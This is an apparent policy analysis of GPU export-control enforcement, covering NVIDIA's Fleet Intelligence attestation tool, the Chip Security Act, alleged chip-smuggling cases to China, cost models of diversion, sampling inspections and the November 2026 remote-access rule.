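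On 30 November, NVIDIA announced a wider requirement that would make Fleet Intelligence compulsory for "non-US Neocloud providers", according to the statement quoted in Mint's *Nvidia announces expanded national security, export control compliance programs*. Neoclouds are companies that specialise in renting out computing power for AI. NVIDIA also promised to keep visiting customers' sites after delivery to check that its products were still there.

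Martin (2026) reported in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that NVIDIA claims Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. That would fill nearly 1,400 of NVIDIA's 72-GPU racks, but it is a small part of what the company has sold. Its cloud service alone runs hundreds of thousands of GPUs. The figure also doesn't distinguish GPUs that can attest from Hopper GPUs that can't, or GPUs abroad from those in the United States.

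NVIDIA gave no start date for the requirement, and TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that the company disclosed no enforcement procedure or penalty. Its obvious sanction is to stop selling to a customer that refuses. This should work on companies that expect to buy more chips, but a shell company that plans to buy once and disappear has much less to lose. A sales executive at International Computer Concepts, a reseller with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that the new US rules were "another hurdle" but that his company would adopt Fleet Intelligence if this helped its customers get approved.

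The requirement also doesn't cover distributors or companies that buy GPUs for their own use. Even for neoclouds, a daily check can't run until someone installs the agent. Exame reports that US prosecutors alleged in a March 2026 indictment that a Southeast Asian intermediary bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. They also alleged that about $510 million of these went to China within a few weeks in spring 2025, while replica servers fooled inspectors. The defendants have not been convicted.

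If the allegations are true, attestation could have exposed the replicas, because an empty server case has no GPU key, but it could not have located the real servers if they went to China without ever running the agent. NVIDIA could close this gap by requiring each GPU to pass a first check within, say, 30 days of delivery and treating any that missed the deadline as unaccounted for, but it has announced no such rule.

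Customers can also refuse site visits. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee on 3 December that computers containing its chips had reached China through "our customers' customers' customer". He also said NVIDIA's general counsel had put Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer, on a no-sale list because Megaspeed had blocked some inspections of shipments, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Huang said NVIDIA had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips. A refused visit, like a GPU that stops reporting, justifies further investigation but does not show where the chips are.

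### What the Chip Security Act would require

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and Representatives Bill Huizenga and Bill Foster were among the sponsors of a House version. The Senate bill gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require that controlled chips be "outfitted with" mechanisms that verify their location. In July 2025, the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* changed "outfitted with" to "secured by" and extended the deadline to one year.

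The newer wording seems to leave more room for software customers install after delivery, such as Fleet Intelligence. The draft also limited Commerce to techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day the bill becomes law. This would prevent Commerce from requiring a technology that is still a design, such as FlexHEG's guarantee processor, but not from requiring a delay measurement on existing GPUs.

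The bill would accept site inspections, sworn statements from companies or signals from the chips, according to Infobae, which drew on reporting by *MIT Technology Review*. The magazine considered signals the hardest to evade, and a September study from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology found them the cheapest.

| Method | What it provides | How an owner could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
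| Site inspection | A view of the equipment on one day | Refuse entry, display replicas or move the chips afterwards |
| Sworn statement | The company's word, with a legal risk if it lies | Lie, then close the company |
| Signal from the chip | Repeated evidence of identity and distance | Keep the chip offline, or relay the signal if the chip doesn't compute the timed reply |

If Commerce let companies choose among the three, a smuggler would probably choose a sworn statement. The methods would work better together, with inspectors visiting sites whose GPUs had stopped sending signals.

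The 2025 bill would also require exporters to notify BIS if they had "credible information" that a chip was in an unauthorised location or that someone had tampered with it to disable, spoof or otherwise circumvent the security mechanism, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Congress proposed Chip Security Act threatens to create new cyber vulnerabilities*. Attestation can detect a wider range of tampering. If an owner altered a GPU's firmware without affecting the location check, the GPU would fail attestation, but the exporter might not have to report it.

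The bill does not seem to require checks of cluster identity, meaning which chips share a baseboard, fabric or cluster. According to Asianet Newsable, the summary of the bill that the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party issued in March 2026 covers location, reports of diversion, and a study of further safeguards against misuse, theft and unauthorised transfer. The reported summary does not mention cluster identity. The study could recommend checking it, but Commerce could meet a location requirement without doing so.

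The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill in March 2026. Its supporters then tried to attach it to the defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. The Senate's version included it in November, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026), but the version the House had passed contained no comparable provisions (Kasanmascheff, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*, 2026).

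On 3 December, Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval needed to put the Act in the final defence bill, Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Her sources said negotiators had made only minimal changes. As of 4 December, Congress had not released the final text or passed the bill. Eastland describes the mechanism as "location tracking or inventory monitoring". If the law allows inventory monitoring as an alternative, companies may be able to comply by recording which chips a customer has, with little independent evidence of where the chips are.

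### Whether location checks are feasible

The sponsors argue that smugglers regularly evade existing controls and that the technology to detect this already exists. Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee, also notes that the White House's AI Action Plan supports location verification. Senator Elizabeth Warren wants every exported chip "tagged so we can tell what country it goes to".

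A law could require location checks for every exported chip, but delay measurements would provide good evidence only for chips that were running, connected and close enough to a landmark.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes NVIDIA, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its requirements new, untested and potentially infeasible. Foster has since told *MIT Technology Review* that NVIDIA's representatives said privately, but never in writing, that the company could comply. NVIDIA did not respond to the magazine's request for comment. Eight months after the association objected, NVIDIA announced that it would require foreign neoclouds to use a tool that it says verifies location.

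The bill is hard to call infeasible if it accepts inspections and sworn statements, which companies and officials already use. The objection that location checks are untested is stronger. NVIDIA has published no test of Fleet Intelligence against an owner who relays messages, replaces GPUs or alters the agent. Commerce could probably require country-level estimates from cooperative customers soon after the Act passed. Before it could require checks that withstand a dishonest owner, there would need to be trials in which testers try to cheat.

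NVIDIA also told *MIT Technology Review* in October 2026 that the diversion found by authorities and the media was insignificant beside the computing capacity China already had. If total diversion is that small, the Act may not justify its cost. But NVIDIA's statement covers only known cases, and the total may be larger.

### The fear of backdoors

According to TRT World, China's top cybersecurity regulator has questioned NVIDIA about whether location features could give the United States a backdoor, a hidden way into a system that bypasses its normal protections. NVIDIA denies that they could.

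Attestation alone doesn't give anyone control of a GPU. An owner's engineers can also inspect Fleet Intelligence's agent to check whether it does more than report data.

The regulator still has reason to worry about what the data reveals. Telemetry from a large site would give an American company a detailed record of how many GPUs the site's owner had and how heavily they were used, and the US government could demand that record. A location check needs much less information, and a system designed only for export enforcement could leave out the rest.

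Attestation can't prove that a GPU has no backdoor, because the GPU would still pass if NVIDIA had put a backdoor in firmware it approved. Chinese reviewers could rule out a backdoor only by examining the closed firmware, and they would need the same access to check a GPU with no location feature.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law is instead concerned that mechanisms required by the Act would create new weaknesses for attackers to exploit. Any monitoring program carries some of this risk. For example, a malicious update to a widely used agent could compromise many owners' servers at once. The risk is easier to manage in a program that owners can inspect and remove than in firmware they can't see, which is a reason to keep as much of the location check as possible outside the GPU. Only the part that computes the timed reply has to run inside the GPU.

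### Foster's licensing proposal and the kill-switch objection

The Chip Security Act would help officials find a diverted chip but would not let them switch it off. Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027. According to Infobae, it would require a licence to operate an advanced processor, and each processor would have to verify its licence before connecting. He has not yet published the details.

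NVIDIA has long opposed such features. In August 2025, it said that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", because these would give hackers a way in, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025). It also argued that there is no such thing as a "good" secret backdoor. Fleet Intelligence is consistent with this position because it cannot disable a GPU.

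NVIDIA's argument is not a strong objection to attestation or location checks, because they only report on a chip. It applies much more directly to Foster's plan, which would give whoever controls the licences power over the chips, as would the lapsing licences that Ansari describes. The licensing system's design could be public, with only the signing key kept private, but an attacker could still steal the key or block renewals.

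The processor itself would also have to enforce the licence, because if the driver on the host checked it, a smuggler could install a driver that skipped the check. GPUs already in service may lack suitable hardware, so a strict version of Foster's rule would mainly affect future models.

Attestation would let the licensing authority confirm that each request came from a genuine GPU. But an owner who could fool the location check could keep renewing the licence of a GPU already in China.

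## How far attestation raises the cost of diversion

Most diverters want a profit. They buy controlled chips at the ordinary price, resell them in China for more, and stop if the cost of getting them there exceeds the price difference. Attestation adds to that cost by exposing certain lies, so the amount it adds depends on which lies they tell.

### How smugglers have moved chips

The simplest way to divert chips is to buy them through a shell company. KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025) reports that Alan Hao Hsu and his Texas company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty to smuggling charges, in what a US attorney called the first conviction in an AI diversion case. The company had almost no assets, and money tied to China paid for the chips. Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips* adds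 that Hao Global had been inactive for about ten years and operated from a vacant office. Between October 2024 and May 2025, it bought or tried to buy $160.8 million of H100 and H200 GPUs. One load went to Singapore and then to Hong Kong, and Hsu's paperwork described it as "Computer Servers". Prosecutors estimate that about $50 million of chips reached China.

Other smugglers disguise the chips. In a related case, the Justice Department alleges that intermediaries bought NVIDIA GPUs by posing as buyers who needed no export licence. It alleges that workers in US warehouses then replaced the NVIDIA labels with those of a made-up company, "SANDKYAN", and that the export papers listed the GPUs as generic computer parts. In October 2026, Malaysian customs officers at Kuala Lumpur's airport found 30 servers, worth about $12 million, that had been falsely declared as ordinary electronic goods,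 according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia seizes $12 million worth of advanced AI chips*.

Some chips are sold more openly. C4ADS (2026) traced purchases by Chinese universities, as well as the Southeast Asian shipments mentioned earlier. Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* reports that the universities often bought GPUs as part of large contracts covering many suppliers' equipment.

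Attestation would not have stopped these shipments in transit. A relabelled GPU still signs with its own key, but a customs officer would have to install the GPU in a working server to check its signature, which is impractical for every box of computer parts. Attestation becomes useful later, when a buyer has to show that it still has the chips.

### The dummy servers

In March 2026, US prosecutors accused three men of faking that evidence. The Justice Department's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* names Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of an American server maker; Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei Sun, an outside broker. The company, Supermicro, is not a defendant.

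In the alleged $2.5 billion scheme mentioned earlier, prosecutors say that the Southeast Asian buyer posed as the servers' end user and that a logistics firm repacked servers in unmarked boxes and sent them to China.

The Justice Department alleges that the defendants filled warehouses with thousands of "dummy" servers, non-working replicas of the real ones, for the server maker's auditors to count. Before a Commerce Department inspection, surveillance cameras allegedly recorded Sun and another broker using a hair dryer to remove labels and serial-number stickers, then attaching them to the replicas and their boxes.

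Sun pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* reported that Liaw has pleaded not guilty and that his trial was due to start on 2 November. Chang was still a fugitive. The allegations against Liaw and Chang remain unproven.

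Cryptographic identity would have exposed the replicas if an inspector had unpacked a random sample, connected it to power and challenged each GPU.

Attestation results need to reach someone outside the company, because an insider who can lift a hold on a shipment can also ignore a missed attestation, however good the evidence. Nonproarchive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) summarises allegations that the server maker's compliance team put shipments on hold, and that Liaw and Chang took steps to remove the holds. Chang also allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases for data-centre space.

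| Deception | What a signed challenge would reveal |
|---|---|
| A shell company poses as the end user | Nothing until the buyer misses a check |
| A genuine GPU carries a false label | The GPU's real identity, once someone powers it up |
| A replica carries a real serial number | No GPU with the expected key is there |
| Export papers misdescribe the chips | Nothing while the chips are switched off |

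### Estimates of scale

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved computing power equal to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure is about a third of China's total AI computing power and 3% of the world's.

Epoch AI reached this by combining two estimates. One starts with the nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents that prosecutors and journalists have reported as diverted, then adjusts for false allegations and undetected cases. The other multiplies the number of Chinese resellers by the number of chips each might sell. Their medians are about 530,000 and 700,000, respectively.

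The undetected share is largely a guess. Epoch AI's central assumption is that about 25% of diversion is detected, with a range of 10% to 80% in its main text but 10% to 60% in a note. Two cases, Supermicro and the Singapore-based cloud company Megaspeed, account for nearly 90% of the reported total. The Megaspeed figure is the gap between the GPUs the company imported and those NVIDIA later counted at its sites. That gap doesn't prove that the missing GPUs went to China.

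Other estimates are similar but not independent. CNAS estimated that smugglers moved about 140,000 chips in 2024, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. The newsletter ChinaTalk started from that figure and estimated a cumulative total of 452,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a range of 194,000 to 1.3 million. Epoch AI also based its reseller estimate on CNAS's method, so an error in that method could affect all three.

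Newer allegations are even larger. El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that a former Megaspeed executive allegedly helped send at least $7.5 billion worth of NVIDIA chips to Chinese companies, though nobody has proved this in court.

NVIDIA says the diversion found in recent court cases was "less than one half of one percent", according to The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs* (2026). In the reported statement, NVIDIA does not say what total the percentage refers to.

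### A simple cost model

A diverter's expected cost per chip is:

C = P + F/N + V + q × L

- P is the cost of buying and handling one chip.
- F is the fixed cost of finding a way to defeat the checks, and N is the number of chips that share it.
- V is the extra cost of applying that method to each chip.
- q is the chance of detection, and L is the loss per chip if that happens, including seized goods and fines.

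Diversion pays if the chip sells for more than C. Epoch AI puts resale prices at roughly 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. The other figures in this example are illustrative.

Suppose a GPU costs $40,000 to buy and handle and resells for $60,000. The chance of detection is 10%, and detection would mean a loss of $50,000. Without attestation, the expected cost is $45,000 and the expected profit is $15,000. Now suppose defeating the checks requires a software flaw that costs $2 million to find and $100 per GPU to use.

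| Cost per GPU | Shipment of 80 | Shipment of 8,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase and handling | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| Share of the fixed cost | $25,000 | $250 |
| Applying the method | $100 | $100 |
| Expected loss from detection | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Total | $70,100 | $45,350 |
| Result at a $60,000 resale price | $10,100 loss | $14,650 profit |

The small shipment is no longer worthwhile, while the large one earns only $350 less per GPU. The break-even point is 135 GPUs, or 17 eight-GPU servers, so a high fixed cost mainly deters small-scale smugglers, who matter least. Many known schemes were larger than that. In one reported by Fortune (2026), prosecutors said 400 A100s reached China, and Epoch AI lists 1,776 GPUs for Hao Global and about 80,000 for the Supermicro case.

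### When cluster checks add a cost per chip

If a smuggler has to extract private keys, the cost grows with the number of GPUs. Cluster checks raise it further by requiring the switches' keys as well. On the Hopper baseboard described earlier, hiding the removal of k GPUs takes k GPU keys and four switch keys, or (k + 4)/k keys per GPU. If each extraction costs $5,000 in labour and ruined parts, hiding the removal of one GPU costs $25,000, compared with $5,000 without cluster checks.

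| GPUs taken from a server of eight | Keys needed | Extraction cost per GPU |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | $25,000 |
| 4 | 8 | $10,000 |
| 8 | 12 | $7,500 |

Without a cluster check, the smuggler would need only one key per GPU, which costs $5,000. The cluster check therefore adds $20,000 per GPU if the smuggler takes one GPU from each server, but only $2,500 if the smuggler takes all eight. In the large shipment, with the same $2 million fixed cost, the smuggler loses $10,250 per GPU by taking one from each server but still makes $7,250 per GPU by taking all eight.

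Moving the whole server intact can be even cheaper. The owner can relay most challenges to the real server abroad, where the GPUs and switches give consistent answers. If the verifier checks location by timing only one GPU per server, the owner needs to extract only that GPU's key and put it on a computer at the approved site, which answers the timed challenges. One $5,000 extraction then covers eight GPUs, at $625 each. If the verifier timed only one GPU in a 72-GPU rack, the extraction would cost about $69 per GPU.

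The verifier can bring the cost back to $5,000 per GPU by choosing at random which GPU to time, because the owner would then need every GPU's key to be sure of answering quickly. This keeps most of the convenience of locating a rack through one component.

A smuggler avoids these per-key costs if a software flaw lets them obtain false signatures from every GPU and switch. Cluster checks would then add mainly to the fixed cost, because the smuggler might need a second flaw for the switches. That cost could be spread over thousands of GPUs.

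The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the Chip Security Act, argues that location checks are a powerful deterrent for large data centres because the owner would have to fake many thousands of chips' locations. The cost model supports this only if faking each chip's location takes separate work. But faking more chips also makes a mistake more likely. If each faked GPU has an independent 0.1% chance of being exposed in a year, the chance of at least one exposure is about 8% for 80 GPUs and over 99.9% for 8,000. One exposed GPU could lead investigators to the rest.

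### The price of staying silent

A smuggler can avoid the cost of defeating the checks by never answering them. F and V are then zero, and only the risk of detection remains. With the same illustrative figures, silence stops paying when:

$40,000 + q × $50,000 > $60,000

That requires a detection chance above 40%, well over Epoch AI's central assumption of 25%. Mandatory checks could raise the chance of detection, because a missing reply would give investigators a reason to visit.

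Higher penalties would also help. David Peters, the Commerce Department's head of export enforcement, suggested to Congress that penalties could start at four times the value of the unlawful transaction, according to Mangalorean's *US warns of AI chip smuggling fueling China's military push*. A penalty of $240,000, four times $60,000, would lower the break-even chance of detection from 40% to about 8%. But fines deter only those who can pay them. A company like Hao Global, which has hardly any assets, loses little from a fine, although the people behind it can still go to prison.

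A seller can also limit repeat diversion by refusing further orders from a buyer whose last shipment of chips hasn't responded to an attestation check. The alleged Supermicro scheme depended on a single buyer placing orders over two years, so a deadline for the first check could have stopped many of the later deliveries.

### How many machines to inspect

Random sampling can find missing chips as well as broken seals. Suppose 100 of 10,000 GPUs are missing, or 1%. Each randomly chosen GPU has a 99% chance of being present, so an inspector who chooses 300 has this chance of finding at least one gap:

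1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

The chance of detecting missing GPUs by checking a sample depends mostly on the share missing, not on the size of the site. A sample of 300 would work about as well at a site with 100,000 GPUs and 1,000 missing as at one with 10,000 GPUs and 100 missing. If only 10 of the 10,000 were missing, the chance of detection would fall to about 26%.

The inspector also has to choose the GPUs individually, not by server. If the thief took the missing 100 GPUs from just 13 servers, an inspector who checked all 304 GPUs in 38 eight-GPU servers would have only about a 33% chance of choosing at least one of those 13. Picking 300 GPUs individually would mean visiting around 270 servers.

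A large sample helps little if inspectors can't tell a dummy from a real GPU. If they spot only one in ten of the dummies they inspect, the chance of detection falls from 95% to 26%. The 95% figure is therefore realistic only if the inspector challenges each sampled GPU.

### Remote checks and inspections together

A September 2026 study by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) found delay checks more cost-effective than inspections. CSET expects the best system to combine delay checks with a small number of inspections.

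Delay checks are cheap because many chips can share the same landmarks. In 2024, IAPS estimated that a scheme would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years, which is under $10 per GPU if spread over 100,000 GPUs. The estimate doesn't include the cost of investigating failures or of building protection against a dishonest owner.

Inspectors are much scarcer. At the hearing where Peters spoke, a member of Congress said BIS had only 11 export control officers checking end users overseas.

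Those officers can use remote checks to decide which GPUs to inspect. Suppose that 9,500 of the 10,000 GPUs pass, and that all 100 missing ones are among the 500 that don't respond. One in five of the unresponsive GPUs is then missing, so an inspector who asks to see 15 of them has about a 97% chance of discovering that at least one is missing. Without the remote results, the inspector would have to ask to see 300 GPUs for a 95% chance.

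This saving disappears if the owner can fake replies for the missing GPUs, because those GPUs will then be among the 9,500 that passed. The regulator should therefore also inspect some of those 9,500, chosen at random so that the owner can't prepare.

### Chips already diverted or kept offline

Attestation can't raise the cost of diversion that has already happened. Hundreds of thousands of smuggled GPUs may already be in China, and their owners have no reason to answer a challenge from an American regulator. The owners can keep using the GPUs until they fail or become obsolete.

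Identity records could still help investigators trace the source of a diverted GPU that turns up later. CNAS (2025) argues that location checks could reveal which devices smugglers took and which exporters and later owners were responsible. The records are useful only if investigators can obtain the GPU's identity.

Outsiders can sometimes identify GPUs without the owner's cooperation. In October 2026, the security firm Lava reported finding 32 B300s, a recent Blackwell model, through monitoring software that their operators had left open to the internet. The software revealed each GPU's unique identifier, and the network addresses appeared to be in China. But the identifiers were unsigned, and Lava warned that a proxy could have disguised the location. The finding, which The Vanguard USA also reports, is a good lead for investigators, but it is weak evidence of the GPUs' location.

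The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the Chip Security Act, suggests periodic on-site audits for lawful sites with no outside connection. Auditing each of these sites takes inspectors' time that delay checks would otherwise save.

### Renting chips that never move

Attestation also can't detect a barred company renting a chip that stays in place. The ChinaTalk newsletter's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* estimates that rented capacity supplies two-fifths of China's AI computing power. If that is right, renting is at least as important as smuggling.

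The United States restricted this practice on 19 November 2026. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the rule requires a licence when a supplier knows that controlled chips are going to a data centre that provides, or will provide, large amounts of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other restricted countries, or to companies whose ultimate parent is based there.

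The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of chip speed used in US export controls. That is roughly 750 H100s or H200s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Linked data centres count together, which makes it harder to stay below the threshold by splitting work between sites.

The rule can also apply after chips are installed. If a foreign data centre starts renting too much capacity to a restricted company, its operator needs a licence even though no chip has moved. Existing providers have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after the effective date, to get one, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

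Attestation can help enforce part of this by verifying how many GPUs a site has, which limits how much capacity the operator could be renting out. A site with 500 H100s can't exceed the threshold unless it is linked to others. But if a site has 10,000, attestation can't show whether a Chinese customer is renting 700 or 7,000 of them.

The rule relies on suppliers and data centres to check who their customers are and who owns those customers. Shell companies are a problem for these checks, because a Chinese company could rent chips through an intermediary in another country.

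Chris McGuire, a former US national security official, told ChinaTalk that the rule's limits also stop at the US border, so Chinese customers could move their rented work from Malaysia to data centres in Virginia. The rule's legal basis may be open to challenge too. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had advised that providing computing capacity was not subject to the export regulations, and had supported a bill to give it the power to regulate this. BIS now maintains that its 2023 rules already prohibited such rentals, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

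If restrictions stop Chinese companies from renting GPUs, those companies may pay more for smuggled ones, which would make smuggling more profitable. In the cost model, a $10,000 increase in the resale price would more than cover the $7,500 per GPU that a smuggler spends extracting the keys of a complete baseboard.

The same rule introduces a licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS considers especially likely to be used for diversion. Buyers with US headquarters are exempt. BIS could now use these licences to require attestation. CNAS had already proposed using export licences to make foreign owners periodically prove where their chips are.

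### What lawful owners pay

Lawful owners would bear most of the cost of any check that applies to every chip. If 3% of GPUs are smuggled, as Epoch AI's central estimate roughly implies, there are about 32 lawful GPUs for each smuggled one. A check that costs lawful owners $100 per GPU would then cost them about $3,200 per smuggled GPU.

The cost of attestation may be reasonable for a delay check that makes diversion much harder, but it is harder to justify for expensive hardware. An enclosure that added 2% to the price of a $40,000 GPU would cost $800 per GPU, or nearly $26,000 for each GPU smuggled. That exceeds the diverter's $20,000 markup in the model, although governments may value keeping a chip out of China at far more than the smuggler's profit.

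The computing time lost to inspections can cost little. If an inspector took 270 eight-GPU servers out of use for an hour each, the owner would lose 2,160 GPU-hours, worth about $6,500 at an illustrative rental price of $3 per GPU-hour. Staff time, security arrangements and interrupted training runs could cost considerably more.

The largest cost might be lost sales. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, asks whether built-in controls would preserve global trust in US technology. If foreign suppliers took 1% of sales in a market of 100,000 GPUs, American companies would lose $40 million at $40,000 per GPU. That is over 40 times IAPS's estimate for running the delay checks. A regulator trying to limit the cost should therefore worry more about what the checks reveal to foreign governments and competitors than about the price of landmarks.
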